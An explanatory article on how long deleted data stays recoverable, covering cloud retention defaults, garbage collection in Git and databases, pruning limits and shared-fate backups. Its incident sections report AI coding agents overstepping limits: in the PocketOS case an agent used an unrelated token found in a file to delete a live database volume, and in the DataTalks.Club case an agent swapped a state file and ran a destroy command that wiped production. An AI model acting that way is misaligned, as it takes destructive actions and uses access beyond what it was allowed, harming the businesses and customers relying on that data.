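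Several data warehouses, which hold large tables for analysis, let users query or restore earlier versions of a table, a feature many of them call time travel. Snowflake's *Understanding & using Time Travel* gives a default of one day, and Google Cloud's *Data retention with time travel and fail-safe* gives seven days for BigQuery. Microsoft's warehouse keeps 30 days of history. Amazon's DynamoDB database offers point-in-time recovery, which customers must turn on, and AWS's *PointInTimeRecoverySpecification* gives a default of 35 days. Google Cloud turns on seven days of soft deletion for new collections of stored files. The table lists these periods and some of the ways recovery can end sooner.

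| Service | Default period | Range | What can end recovery early |
|---|---|---|---|
| AWS RDS | 7 days from the console, 1 day otherwise | 0–35 days | Setting the period to 0 turns automated backups off |
| AWS DynamoDB | 35 days once turned on | 1–35 days | Shortening the period |
| Microsoft Azure SQL Database | 7 days | 1–35 days, or 1–7 on the Basic tier | Deleting the server, unless long-term backups exist |
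| Google Cloud Cloud SQL | 7 or 15 days, by edition | 1–365 days | Deleting the database instance, unless the owner chose to keep its backups |
| Neon | 6 hours free, 1 day paid | Up to 6 hours, 7 days or 30 days, by plan | Shortening the period |
| Supabase daily backups | 7, 14 or up to 30 days, by plan | Set by the plan | Deleting the project |
| Snowflake | 1 day | 0–1 day, or 0–90 on Enterprise | Shortening the period, or dropping a database with a shorter period than its tables |
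| Google Cloud BigQuery | 7 days, then 7 more for emergencies | 2–7 days for the first stage | Leaving too little time for an emergency restore to finish |
| Databricks | 7 days of data files, 30 days of log | Adjustable | Deleting old data files by hand |
| Microsoft data warehouse | 30 days | 1–120 days | Shortening the period |
| Google Cloud Cloud Storage | 7 days | 0, or 7–90 days | Deleting the project |

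Microsoft has since begun a public preview of soft deletion for whole database servers (*Restore-AzSqlServer*), so the entry for Azure SQL Database may soon be out of date.

Customers have less than the full seven days of BigQuery's emergency stage to recover a table, because they cannot query the data directly and must first ask Google Cloud's support staff for access. They must then finish copying the table before the stage ends, and copies of very large tables can time out and need several attempts.

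A company may be relying on a default retention period that the service has since changed. In August 2023, according to Neon's *History retention and point-in-time restore*, Neon kept seven days of history by default. It still recommends seven days for production databases, because errors may go unnoticed for several days, but the default on its paid plans is now one day. Replit's *March 14, 2025* (2025), a changelog for its coding platform, announced that customers could adjust the history period of their Neon databases to manage costs.

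### Changing the period can delete history

Lengthening a retention period does not restore history that a service has already discarded, and shortening it may discard more at once. If a Snowflake customer cuts a table's period from ten days to one, the history from days two to ten moves out of the customer's reach, although the background process that moves it may take some time. A change to the account-wide setting can also affect more data than intended, because it applies to every database and table without its own setting.

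DynamoDB also drops history when the customer shortens the recovery period, according to AWS's *Enable point-in-time recovery in DynamoDB*. Shortening it saves no money, because the price is the same for one day as for 35. Turning point-in-time recovery off and on again restarts the history from zero, according to AWS's *Point-in-time backups for DynamoDB*.

An agent tidying up an account's settings might reduce a DynamoDB table's recovery period from 35 days to one. If a person notices an hour later and changes it back, the table will still have only about one day of history and will need another 34 days to rebuild the rest. An approval rule that treated this as an ordinary, reversible settings change would be wrong, because the table can no longer be restored to a point before a mistake made two weeks earlier and not yet noticed.

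In other services, shortening or lengthening the retention period does not affect items that are already deleted. BigQuery keeps a deleted table for the period in force when the user deleted it, and Cloud Storage does the same for files. A BigQuery customer who needs more time can save a separate snapshot of the table as it was before the deletion, as long as the table is still recoverable.

The order of deletions can also affect how long data stays recoverable. If a Snowflake table has a 90-day retention period and its database has a one-day period, dropping the database leaves the table recoverable for only one day. Dropping the table before the database preserves the table's 90 days.

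### Why companies do not keep every copy

Longer retention costs more. Supabase charges $100 a month for seven days of point-in-time recovery, $200 for 14 and $400 for 28. If detection delays followed the exponential pattern above, those periods would cover about 30, 50 and 75 percent of mistakes. Going from 14 days to 28 would therefore cover another quarter of mistakes for an extra $200 a month, which is a low price for a company that could not survive losing its payment records but a high one if the data could be rebuilt in an afternoon.

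Google describes a cheaper arrangement with several tiers. A team might keep snapshots taken a few hours apart for a few days, and full and incremental backups made every two days for much longer. If the team kept those backups for 60 days, it would have at least 58 days to notice a mistake, but restoring from one could lose up to two days of work.

Privacy law also limits how long companies can keep copies. The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires organisations to keep personal data no longer than they need it for its purpose. It also gives people a right, with exceptions, to have their data erased without undue delay. It sets no number of days for backups, so each organisation has to choose a period it can defend. If the small company erases a customer's record and later restores a backup made before the erasure, the record returns, so the company needs a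 way to repeat its erasures after a restore.

Google Music's faulty program was meant to meet a privacy commitment by removing tracks that users had deleted. The engineers had to stop it to prevent further losses, but keeping it off delayed the deletions that users had requested.

A provider's deletion schedule can make data look more recoverable than it is. When a customer deletes a project, Google Cloud may keep the project's data for an internal recovery period of up to 30 days. An older Google Cloud white paper says deletion from active systems typically takes about two months and long-term backups keep data for up to 180 days. Those backups protect Google against disasters, and a customer who notices a mistake on day 150 should not expect to recover anything from them.

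Old copies are also a security risk, since a thief can take customer records from a forgotten backup long after the company has removed them from the live system. But deleting copies quickly helps an intruder who destroys data and hopes nobody notices until the backups have expired. *Self-Securing Storage*, by Strunk, Goodson and colleagues, proposed storage devices that keep old versions for a set time, whatever commands the connected computer sends. Neither an intruder who controlled the computer nor a mistaken agent could then delete the history. The drawback is that the owner cannot erase it early either, even for a good reason.

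### Destroying keys and holding copies

Sometimes an organisation wants deletion to be final. One method listed in Google Cloud's white paper is cryptographic erasure, which means destroying the key to encrypted data so that nobody can read it. This works on every copy at once, including those on tapes that would take weeks to find and overwrite. If each customer's data has its own key, a company can erase one customer's data from all its backups without affecting anyone else's.

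Destroying the wrong encryption key is hard to recover from. Cloud SQL can store backups in a vault that prevents anyone from deleting them before a set date. But if the customer manages the database's encryption key, the backups in the vault use the same key. Destroying that key would make the backups unreadable, whatever their retention period. An AI agent with permission to destroy keys can therefore make an undo impossible without deleting any backups.

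Lawsuits, by contrast, push companies to keep records longer. Under the US Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, a court can impose measures on a party that loses electronic records it should have kept for litigation, if it failed to take reasonable steps to preserve them and they can't be restored or replaced. If the party meant to deprive its opponent of the evidence, the court may decide the case against it. Companies that expect a lawsuit therefore suspend routine deletion of the relevant records, a step known as a legal hold. The GDPR allows for this by exempting data needed for legal claims from the right to erasure.

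A hold is useful after an ordinary mistake too. Once the bookkeeper reports the missing payments, the administrator should first place a hold on Tuesday's backup so that the retention rule cannot delete it while people investigate.

Records kept for courts or auditors may not help undo a mistake, however long they last. Google distinguishes a backup, which engineers can load back into an application, from an archive, which they cannot. A company might archive its audit logs every month and keep them for seven years. If retrieving them took a week, that would be acceptable during a month-long audit. The small company could use such an archive to check which customers had paid, but someone would have to re-enter the payments by hand.

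## Garbage collection and pruning

Under a retention period, a system deletes a copy when it reaches a set age. Many systems also delete old data when nothing refers to it any more or when newer copies need the space. Either kind of deletion can happen before anyone notices a mistake, so a system that is working as designed can delete the data needed to undo it.

### How mark-and-sweep works

Garbage collectors commonly use a method called mark-and-sweep. The software starts from its roots, a list of items it always keeps, such as the branches of a programming project. It marks every item it can reach by following references from the roots, either directly or through other items. It then sweeps through storage and deletes everything unmarked.

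Suppose the small company's website keeps its product pages in a database and its pictures in a separate file store, and a nightly job deletes pictures that no page refers to. An employee deletes the wrong page on Tuesday afternoon. That night the job deletes the twelve pictures that only that page used. On Wednesday an administrator restores the page from a database backup, but its links to the twelve pictures are broken.

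Many collectors keep unmarked items for a grace period, usually to protect work in progress, because a program often stores a new item just before adding the reference to it. Git's manual gives this reason for its two-week grace period and warns that some risk of corruption remains. As a side effect, the delay gives people time to recover from a mistake. An administrator who was sure that no other program was writing could set the period to zero without damaging the project, but people would then have no time to recover unmarked items before the collector deleted them.

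### An abandoned commit in Git

A Git commit refers to the files in one version of a project and to the commit before it. A branch is a name that points to the newest commit in a line of work. *Maintenance and Data Recovery*, a chapter of Git's online book, gives an example of an accidental loss in a project with five commits. A user runs a hard reset, which moves the branch back to the third commit. The fourth and fifth are still on the disk, but no branch leads to them because each commit refers only to the one before it.

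The reflog, Git's local record of where branches have pointed, still lists the fifth commit. The user finds its identifier there and creates a new branch at that commit, which makes both lost commits reachable again. To simulate a worse accident, the user then deletes the new branch and the reflog. The command `git fsck`, which checks the project's storage, can still find the fifth commit by listing objects that nothing refers to. Both methods fail once Git has deleted the commits themselves.

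Git's roots include branches, tags, the reflog, local records of branches on other machines, and the index, which lists the changes a user has staged for the next commit. These are the default time limits:

| What Git keeps | Default limit |
|---|---|
| Reflog entry for a commit that is still part of the branch | 90 days |
| Reflog entry for a commit that is no longer part of the branch | 30 days |
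| Object that no root leads to | 2 weeks from its modification date |
| Record of an extra working folder that has gone missing | 3 months |

The reset removed the two commits from the branch, so the 30-day limit applies to them. The two-week period may not extend this, because Git counts it from the object's modification date, not from the day the object became unreachable. If the user wrote and abandoned the commits on March 1, a cleanup on April 1 could remove the reflog entries and then delete the commits in the same run. The commits could last longer if Git had rewritten them into a new storage file in the meantime, because that can give them a newer modification date.

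A file that an agent staged but never committed is less protected. A hard reset removes it from the index, and the reflog does not list it because no branch ever pointed to it. Its contents may last two weeks, but `git fsck` shows them without a file name.

Users can also remove the protection by following ordinary advice. The same chapter explains how to remove a large file added to a project by mistake. The user rewrites the history without the file, deletes the reflog, runs garbage collection and then prunes with no grace period. In the example, this shrinks the project's main storage from almost 5 megabytes to 8 kilobytes. An agent asked to shrink a project might well follow these steps. It would remove the large file, but also every other abandoned commit, including any that a colleague still hoped to recover. Git can write the pruned objects to another folder, but only if the user chooses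 that option.

### A change in when Git cleans up

Expired reflog entries stay until a cleanup removes them. Git starts cleanups automatically after some ordinary commands, but under its old default strategy these usually did nothing, because a full cleanup began only when a project had about 6,700 separately stored objects or more than 50 packs, the compressed files in which Git groups objects. A small project with little activity could keep expired entries for years, so someone might still find an old commit long after the 30 days were over.

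Git changed its default maintenance strategy in version 2.54, according to GitHub's *Highlights from Git 2.54* (2026). The new "geometric" strategy combines packs gradually and avoids most slow, complete rebuilds. In *builtin/maintenance* (2026), the proposal for the change, Steinhardt explains that the old strategy skipped all maintenance when a project's objects were in good order, while the new one decides separately for each task. The new strategy may therefore delete reflog entries from a project that the old one would have left alone. By default, it does this once about 100 entries in the main reflog have expired, according to Git's documentation.

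The change revealed that some of Git's own tests relied on expired reflog entries not being deleted. The tests use fixed dates from 2005, so every new reflog entry counts as expired as soon as Git writes it. The tests that needed those entries had worked by "pure chance", as Steinhardt puts it, because the old strategy never got as far as deleting them. The new strategy did delete them, so Steinhardt had to turn off expiry for those tests. Users who rely on recovering data after it expires may also be surprised to find it gone, although the limits in the manual have not changed.

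The abandoned commits themselves may last longer under the new strategy. One complete rebuild moves them into a separate pack, and only a later rebuild can delete them. A user may therefore lose the reflog entry first and have to search for the right commit in a long list from `git fsck`.

### What a fresh clone lacks

A clone is a new copy of a Git project, usually made over a network. It contains the commits that the original's branches and tags lead to, but not the original's reflog, which records only changes in the local repository (the project's storage on one machine). An ordinary clone also lacks abandoned commits, staged changes and uncommitted files, which people often need after a mistake, although the programmer sitaramc describes the reflog as the only thing people lose when they clone a project as a backup.

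Shared repositories on a server may have no reflog either. Git's developers turned reflogs on by default because both new and experienced users were finding out too late that they had forgotten to enable them. They left reflogs off for repositories without a working folder, the kind servers normally use, partly because there was no easy way to prune old entries in them. If an agent forcibly replaces a colleague's branch on such a server, only the grace period protects the old commits there. The colleague's own computer may be the best place to look for them.

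Agents that run on rented machines often start from a fresh clone, which the operator discards when the task ends. The clone's reflog covers only that task and is lost with the clone. Coding agents also often work in an extra working folder attached to an existing repository. This folder has its own record of the commits checked out there, and removing the folder in the normal way deletes that record. Commits on a named branch survive, but commits the agent made without a branch lose the entry that protected them from garbage collection. An agent can avoid this by creating a branch or tag before a risky command, ideally on the server too, because branches and tags do not expire.

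### Old rows in databases

Many databases keep old versions of rows so that several people can use a table at once. When someone updates or deletes a row in PostgreSQL, the old version stays in the table because a transaction (a group of operations that the database treats as one unit) may still have to read it. The transactions open at that moment are, in effect, the roots. Once no transaction can still have to read the old version, a cleanup command called VACUUM reclaims the space, according to PostgreSQL's manual.

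The blog post *mvcc and vacuum* (2017) explains that VACUUM can skip the parts of a table that have not changed since its last run. It removes dead row versions from the rest and frees their space for new data. It initially leaves a marker in place of each removed version, but the marker does not contain the row's old values.

Suppose the employee had deleted every row of the payments table instead of dropping the table. A long report that had started at 5:10, in a transaction with a fixed view of the data, could still read all the payments at 5:20, though nobody else could. Once the report finished, VACUUM could remove them. By default, PostgreSQL's automatic cleanup checks for tables to clean about once a minute, and it normally cleans a table after roughly a fifth of the rows have changed, so the payments would probably last only minutes. Specialists can sometimes read dead rows from the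 raw files, but PostgreSQL has no ordinary command for it. A database can also discard data that another machine still needs. In 2017, GitLab's main database removed log segments that a standby server had not yet copied.

Oracle's database changes the row itself and saves the old values in a separate undo area, which lets users query a table as it was earlier. By default, it tries to keep these values for at least 15 minutes. It may keep them much longer if there is room, but it can overwrite them sooner if new transactions need the space. An administrator can guarantee the period, but then new changes may fail when the area is full. The bookkeeper noticed the mistake almost nineteen hours later, so even a guaranteed 15 minutes would not have helped.

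Revision history in an application can have a similar gap. Google found it useful for recovering from some kinds of corruption but not from most accidental deletions, because some implementations delete an item's history along with the item.

### Deletion markers in distributed databases

Apache Cassandra, a database that keeps copies of each row on several servers, deletes a row by writing a marker called a tombstone. If it erased the row instead, a server that had been offline would still have the old copy and could copy it back to the others. Cassandra keeps tombstones for ten days by default to give administrators time to bring every server up to date.

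For ten days, `gc_grace_seconds` protects the tombstone, which records that a row was deleted, but not the row's contents. When Cassandra merges its data files during that time, it can discard the old values needed for an undo and keep only the tombstone. The setting's name makes it easy to mistake for a recovery window, so an agent that reads it may wrongly report that deleted rows can be restored for ten days.

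### Old versions of large tables

Delta Lake (used by Databricks) and Apache Iceberg are table formats that store large tables as collections of files. Each version of a table lists its files, and most changes add new files instead of altering old ones. A file is still needed if it belongs to any version that the system has to keep.

In Iceberg, which calls each version a snapshot, the roots are the snapshots that have not expired. By default, its expiry command removes snapshots more than five days old but keeps at least one. It then deletes the files that no remaining snapshot uses. Snapshots age even when nobody changes the table, so a table with one mistaken update last week may have no earlier version left. A user can keep a particular snapshot by tagging it, and tags do not expire by default.

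A second Iceberg command deletes orphans, files that no version of the table refers to. By default, it skips files less than three days old, because a job may still be writing files that it has not yet added to the table. Git has a grace period for the same reason. If an administrator shortened Iceberg's three-day period and a job took longer than expected, the cleanup could delete the job's files and damage the table.

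A collector can also miss references that are stored elsewhere. Delta Lake offers a "shallow clone", a second table that points to the first table's files instead of copying them. An agent might make one before a risky change and report it as a backup. But in the open-source version, cleaning up the first table doesn't check whether a clone still uses its files. If an agent replaces a file in the first table, the cleanup can delete the old file after the seven days of protection, and the clone can no longer read it. A deep clone avoids this by copying the files, but it takes longer and uses more storage.

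### Software versions needed for a rollback

Software teams often undo a faulty release with a rollback, which means running the previous version again. Many teams package each version as a container image, a bundle of the program and the other software it needs, and keep the images in a central store called a registry. Kubernetes, the most widely used system for running containers, keeps records of ten old versions of an application by default, but each record contains only the name of an image, not the image itself.

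Container images have their own cleanup rules. When a server's disk is more than 85 percent full, Kubernetes by default deletes images that no container on that server is using, until usage falls to 80 percent. This is usually harmless, because the server can download an image again from the registry. But the registry may also delete images, for instance all but the newest twenty or those that no longer have a label, and it often has no record of which version an application might have to return to.

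If the registry has deleted the previous image, the rollback command may still report success, because it has updated the record of which version should run. The servers then fail to download the image. If versions are replaced gradually, as is usual, the faulty release keeps running in the meantime. To rely on rollbacks, a team needs a cleanup rule that protects every image in the list of old versions as well as those now running.

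### Google Music's runaway deletion

A deletion program can also remove data that its own rules should protect. Google Music ran a faulty program of this kind in 2012, which Google had redesigned because the service was growing quickly. The program worked in stages. One stage deleted the metadata of tracks that users had removed, including the reference from each track to its audio, and another deleted the audio. Nothing seemed wrong after the first stage ran, so engineers let the second run.

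A month later, an engineer investigating a user's complaint found a track that was missing the reference to its audio. Restoring the reference would repair a track only if the audio still existed, and the second stage had been deleting audio too. If the second stage had waited long enough for users to complain, Google could have repaired many more tracks without its backup tapes.

The cause was a race condition, a fault that occurs only when separate processes run in an unlucky order. Google explains how these faults arise in large deletion programs. Engineers often process a short-lived copy of the data to avoid overloading the live service. They might schedule one stage three hours after another and assume that the earlier stage has finished. As the data grows, the earlier stage takes longer, until it has not finished with some of the data when the later stage starts. The later stage can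 then delete the wrong items. At first this affects only a tiny fraction of the data, so the program appears to work.

Google Music's engineers had allowed large margins for error. But the early stages slowed down as the service grew, and the engineers sped up other parts to keep deleting data as quickly as the privacy policy required. Both changes made the fault more likely, and the redesign increased the risk further. A mark-and-sweep collector can fail in much the same way. If a user restores a track from the trash after the collector has finished marking but before it sweeps, the collector may still delete it.

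The tape software could not handle a single restore of that size, so engineers split the recovery into 5,475 jobs. Starting them by hand at one command a minute would have taken almost four days, so the engineers wrote a program to do it. A vendor left 1,862 of the 5,337 tapes out of the first deliveries, and another 17 tapes were bad. Google could rebuild the missing files from extra data it had stored on other tapes, but trucks had to fetch those tapes too. The team had estimated two days for the recovery, but it took five, not counting the interruption by another failure.

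Google then redesigned the program again and added alerts for mass deletions. Engineers are often reluctant to set such alerts because the number of items each user deletes varies so much. Google suggests counting deletions across all users and alerting only at an extreme level, such as ten times the 95th percentile. If a service deletes fewer than 10,000 items in 95 percent of hours, the alert would go off at 100,000 an hour. This could catch an agent that suddenly empties a file store. It would probably miss a fault that deleted an extra 1,000 items an hour, even though that would add up to 720,000 in a month.

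### Limits on number and space

Pruning rules usually depend only on how many copies there are or how much space they take up, not on whether anything still references them. Snapshots are especially vulnerable to space limits because they often share storage with live data. Google notes that they also save less space when data changes quickly.

Many snapshots use copy-on-write. The first time someone overwrites a block of data after the snapshot, the system saves the block's old contents in a reserved area. If that area fills up, a traditional snapshot in LVM, Linux's volume manager, becomes wholly invalid because the system has nowhere to save the next block. The live disk keeps working, so users notice nothing.

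Suppose the small company reserves 20 gigabytes for a snapshot and its staff normally overwrite 2 gigabytes of old data a day, so the snapshot lasts about ten days. If an agent mistakenly rewrites 25 gigabytes of files in one afternoon, it fills the reserved area and invalidates the snapshot before the agent finishes. The company can't then use the snapshot to undo the mistake, though it could have undone a smaller one. LVM can enlarge the area automatically if an administrator turns this on and the disk has free space.

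Windows has a similar feature called shadow copies, which lets users recover earlier versions of files. When these reach their storage limit, Windows deletes the oldest to make room. It can also delete all the shadow copies of a disk if their storage cannot grow fast enough while a lot of data is being written. Windows records this in its event log, but a user may not find out until they look for an earlier version and the list is empty.

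Pruning can also break a chain of incremental backups, each of which contains only the changes since the previous backup. Suppose the company makes a full backup every Sunday and an incremental one every other night of the week, and a script deletes any backup file more than seven days old. On the second Monday, the script deletes the first Sunday's full backup, now eight days old. The six incremental backups from that week remain, but they can't be restored without that full backup. The oldest state the company can restore is now the second Sunday's, from only one day earlier. The recovery window grows again during the week, until the script cuts it back to one day the following Monday.

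Good backup software keeps track of these dependencies. It keeps the full backup until the last incremental backup that depends on it has expired, or merges later changes into it. A script, storage rule or agent that works only from file names and dates lacks this information. The full backup is the oldest file and usually the largest, so it is the one an agent trying to free space would be most likely to delete.

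### How faster agents shorten the recovery window

A limit on the number of copies sets the recovery window only indirectly. If a system keeps the newest *N* copies and makes *r* copies per unit of time, a copy lasts until *N* newer ones have replaced it, so

recovery window = *N* ÷ *r*.

A system that keeps 100 copies and makes 20 a day has a five-day window. If an agent takes over the work and the system makes 20 copies an hour, the window shrinks to five hours, even though nobody has changed a setting and a report on the system would still show 100 good copies. If a mistake happened at 5:15 on Tuesday afternoon, the system would delete the last copy from before it at about 10:15 that night, long before the bookkeeper noticed the mistake at noon on Wednesday.

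The same calculation applies to the ten old versions that Kubernetes keeps. A team that releases software twice a week can go back about five weeks. An agent that releases a version every fifteen minutes while trying to fix a fault replaces the whole list in two and a half hours. When the limit is on space, the window is roughly the available space divided by the rate at which the system saves old data. An agent that changes data ten times as fast shortens that window to a tenth.

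The average rate of copying can be misleading, because the window depends on how soon the next *N* copies arrive. An agent may make 20 copies a day for months and then get stuck on a broken file. If it saves a copy before each attempted repair and makes 100 attempts in 40 minutes, every remaining copy contains the broken file. Agents that share one limit also shorten each other's windows. Five agents that each make 20 copies a day would replace all 100 copies in one day, and a careful agent could lose its copies because a busy one saves so many.

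Time limits don't have this weakness. Git's 30-day limit stays the same even if an agent makes a thousand commits, but storage use grows. To keep five days of copies at 20 an hour, a system would have to store 2,400 of them. If storage runs out, the system must either delete copies early or stop accepting changes. An operator who lets the agent run without approval because its changes are reversible should prefer that the system stop accepting changes, since someone will at least learn from the interruption that it can no longer keep copies for the full period.

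Another solution is to thin out copies as they age. A system might keep one copy an hour for a day, one a day for a month, and one a month for a year. These copies, about 66 in all, reach back a year however fast the agent works. But the older copies are further apart, and a fast agent makes more changes between them. At 20 changes an hour around the clock, restoring a daily copy to undo one change could discard up to 480 changes.

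## Backups deleted together with the original

Retention rules and storage limits usually remove the oldest copies first, so people can often undo a recent mistake. But one event can destroy the original and every copy at once if they all depend on the same thing. Engineers sometimes call this shared fate. The small company could lose fourteen good backups of its payments table at the same time as the table itself.

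### What copies and originals can share

| What they share | How one event can remove both |
|---|---|
| Owner record | Deleting a database's entry in the provider's system also deletes the backups listed under it |
| Deletion command | A cleanup command removes a whole group of resources, snapshots included |
| Credential | Anyone who holds one key can delete the data and then the backups |
| Account | The provider closes or suspends the account that contains both |
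| Building | A fire destroys the disks that hold both |

Providers have a reason to tie backups to an owner record, because otherwise backups of databases deleted long ago would pile up. A cascading delete removes a record and then everything that belongs to it.

Extra copies give little protection against an event that destroys every copy. Suppose the original and its backup each have a chance *p* of failing independently in a given year, and an event that destroys both has a chance *c*. The chance of losing everything is then *c* + (1 − *c*)*p*². If *p* is 1 percent and *c* is zero, that is 1 in 10,000. If *c* is 0.2 percent, it is about 21 in 10,000, and adding a second backup exposed to the same event lowers it only to about 20 in 10,000.

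### The PocketOS deletion

PocketOS makes software that car rental businesses use for reservations, payments and vehicle tracking. On April 24, 2026, an AI coding agent deleted its live database. The founder, Jer Crane, in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, gave this sequence of events:

1. The agent, Cursor running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine task in the staging environment, a test version of the software.
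2. It ran into a credential that did not match, and it tried to fix the problem by deleting a volume, a disk that PocketOS rented from its hosting company, Railway.
3. It looked for a token (a key that lets a program use an outside service) and found one in a file unrelated to the task. PocketOS had created that token to add and remove web domains.
4. It sent Railway's programming interface, or API, a single request to delete the volume. Railway's software carried out the request without asking for confirmation.
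5. The volume held the live database. Its backups disappeared from view along with it.

The deletion took nine seconds. When Crane asked for an explanation, the agent wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging. A model's explanation of its own behavior is weak evidence of the cause, but the request did contain only the volume's identifier, which didn't show whether the volume was for testing or live use.

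Crane wrote that every Railway token has full power over the customer's systems. But Abdelwahab wrote in Railway's account of the incident, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, that customers could already limit a token to one workspace or project, and that PocketOS's token covered the whole account. Abdelwahab concedes that the page for creating tokens did not make the right choice obvious. A token limited to staging would probably have prevented the loss. But the limits Abdelwahab describes restrict where a token works, not which operations it allows, so PocketOS could not have made one that only managed domains.

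### Two accounts of the missing backups

Crane wrote that Railway stores a volume's backups inside the volume, so deleting the volume also deletes its backups. The newest backup PocketOS could find was three months old. The company restored it, but when people arrived to collect rental cars on Saturday morning, the rental businesses had no record of their bookings. Crane spent the day helping the businesses reconstruct reservations from payment records, calendars and emails. Some newer customers had no account in the restored database, although the payment service was still billing them.

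Abdelwahab gives a different account, in which the request triggered a cascading delete that made the backups "look unavailable" in Railway's dashboard. Railway also keeps disaster backups at another site in case of hardware failure or the loss of a data center, whether or not a customer has set up their own. Railway recovered PocketOS's database, and Crane announced this on April 27, according to Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026). In Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'*, Railway confirms that it keeps both kinds of backup, but neither this statement nor Abdelwahab's account identifies which copy Railway used for the recovery.

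Both accounts may be partly right. Railway's documentation page *Backups* describes the backups as copy-on-write, and Railway charges only for data that they do not share with the volume or with other backups. That makes them snapshots, and the page still warned in early December 2026 that wiping a volume deletes them all. But deleting an entry from a list does not always erase the underlying data immediately, so Railway's staff may have been able to recover backups that Crane could not see. Either way, PocketOS had no backup to select that weekend, and more than 30 hours after the deletion Railway still could not tell Crane whether recovery was possible.

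The same documentation describes other ways to lose a backup. Customers can restore a backup only to the project and environment it came from, so someone who deleted the whole project would have nowhere to restore it. After a restore, the old volume stays in the project but is disconnected, and any backups newer than the restored one stay with it. An agent cleaning up unused volumes could easily delete that volume and its backups.

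Railway also offers point-in-time recovery for PostgreSQL, which copies the log and regular full backups to a separate storage area and keeps about four weeks of history. These copies should survive the loss of a volume, but the storage area belongs to the same customer, and a token with power over the whole account might be able to delete it too.

### A delay that applied only to the dashboard

If a person had deleted the volume in Railway's dashboard, PocketOS would have had 48 hours to cancel the deletion, but the API deleted it immediately. Abdelwahab explains that automated scripts had long relied on the API to carry out requests without further steps. Agents often use the API, so they lacked the safeguard that dashboard users had.

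Railway has since added the 48-hour delay to deletions through the API, and it now delays deleting the backups too. When the customer sungkhum asked about the incident in the Railway forum thread *Any changes to protect database backups from volume delete?*, a reply confirmed that the dashboard had offered the delay for some time. Before the change, an approval rule that classed "delete a Railway volume" as reversible would therefore have been wrong for deletions through the API, though correct for those made in the dashboard.

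Two days is also a short window. If an agent deleted a little-used volume at 5:15 p.m. on a Friday and no one noticed until 9:00 a.m. on Monday, the window would have closed almost sixteen hours earlier.

### The DataTalks.Club deletion

DataTalks.Club runs free online courses, and its course platform held two and a half years of homework, projects and scores. In *How I Dropped Our Production Database and Now Pay 10% More*, Alexey Grigorev, who runs the platform and writes as alexeyondata, describes how an agent deleted it in February 2026. The agent, Claude Code, was using Terraform, a tool that creates and deletes cloud resources from a written description. Terraform lists the resources it manages in a state file.

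Grigorev was moving another website to AWS and added it to the course platform's Terraform setup, which saved perhaps $5 to $10 a month. Claude had advised keeping the two separate. The state file, Terraform's record of the existing platform, was still on Grigorev's old computer, so Terraform began to create a second set of resources. Grigorev noticed the long list of resources, stopped the process and asked the agent to delete only the duplicates.

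While the agent was doing this, Grigorev copied the old Terraform folder, including its state file, to the new computer. The agent unpacked the folder and replaced the current state file with the old one, which listed the live platform. It then proposed `terraform destroy`, which deletes everything listed in the state file, as a cleaner option than deleting the duplicates one by one. Grigorev thought that sounded logical and did not stop the agent. At about 11 p.m. on February 26, the command deleted the database, the servers and the network around them.

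The proposal would have been reasonable with the other state file, because the same command in the same folder would have deleted only the duplicates. A reviewer who read only `terraform destroy` could not have known which resources it would delete, but a printed list of them would have included the live database.

AWS's event log still listed an automated snapshot made at 2 a.m., but Grigorev could not open it, and the console showed no snapshots. Grigorev paid for a higher level of support, which added about 10 percent to the monthly bill. AWS's staff confirmed that the request had deleted the database and all its snapshots. They then found a snapshot that Grigorev could not see, and restored it 24 hours after the deletion. One table contained 1,943,200 rows. If this was the 2 a.m. snapshot, it would have lacked any homework submitted in the 21 hours before the deletion.

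### Which snapshots AWS deletes with a database

Amazon RDS, the database service that DataTalks.Club used, treats automated backups and manual snapshots differently. When a customer deletes a database, AWS also deletes its automated backups unless the deletion request includes an option to retain them, and retained backups still expire at the end of their retention period. Manual snapshots remain until someone deletes them. AWS can also take a final snapshot just before deleting the database, which lasts like a manual one, but the request can include an option to skip this step.

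A single request can therefore delete a database, skip the final snapshot and remove every automated backup. An agent that checks for backups before a deletion may find seven and conclude that the deletion is safe, even though the same request will delete all seven. It would need to check whether the backups are automated or manual, and whether the request would delete the automated ones. Manual snapshots are safer unless Terraform created them and tracks them in the same state file as the database, in which case `terraform destroy` would delete them too.

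### Relying on copies that the provider never promised

Both companies recovered their data because their providers had copies that the companies could not see and had no promise of getting back. Railway keeps its disaster backups for failures of its own equipment and buildings. Grigorev reports no explanation from AWS for its hidden snapshot. DataTalks.Club waited a day for its data. Grigorev learned within about an hour and a half that AWS had a snapshot, but not whether AWS could restore it. PocketOS waited about three days, at first without knowing whether any recent copy still existed.

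Two successes are weak evidence about how often this works. A company whose provider found nothing may prefer not to write about it. Crane also got unusual attention by publicly contacting Railway's chief executive within ten minutes and writing a post that spread widely. The small company's bookkeeper might still be waiting in an ordinary support queue when the hidden copy expires.

In Waghmare and Sufi's classes, a recovery that depends on another company's staff is R3 at best, so an agent should ask every time. It should not treat deleting an RDS database as restorable just because AWS once restored one. A late recovery can also create work. PocketOS had been operating from its three-month-old backup since the weekend, so it probably had to merge the recovered data with what its customers had entered since then.

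### When the provider deletes or suspends an account

In 2024 UniSuper, an Australian pension fund with more than 647,000 members, lost much of its computing system, though no one had asked to delete it. Google Cloud's *Sharing details on a recent incident impacting one of our customers* (2024) traces the loss to early 2023, when Google's staff used an internal tool to set up a private cloud, a group of servers reserved for the fund. They left one field blank, so the software set a one-year term. When the year ended, Google's systems deleted the private cloud. They sent no warning, because only deletions requested by customers triggered one. A rule requiring approval for dangerous actions would not have prevented the deletion, because it resulted from a field left blank a year earlier.

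In the first explanation of the deletion, a joint statement with Google Cloud, UniSuper (2024) said that it had duplicated its systems in two geographies, that the deletion had affected both, and that backups with another provider had minimized the loss of data. The Pragmatic Engineer's *Google Cloud deletes Australian trading fund's infra* (2024) concludes that without those backups the fund would have lost everything it kept with Google.

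Google's later review casts doubt on that conclusion. It describes a single private cloud spread over two zones of one region. Google says that backups in its ordinary storage service in the same region survived and were "instrumental" in the recovery, along with backup software from another company. Google has an interest in this version, but UniSuper's statement now carries a note referring readers to the review. On either account, only backups outside the deleted private cloud helped with the recovery. Even with good backups, UniSuper's members could not use its online services for nine days, according to iTnews' *UniSuper's Google cloud deletion traced to "blank parameter" in setup*. The Pragmatic Engineer puts the outage at more than two weeks, from April 29 to May 15.

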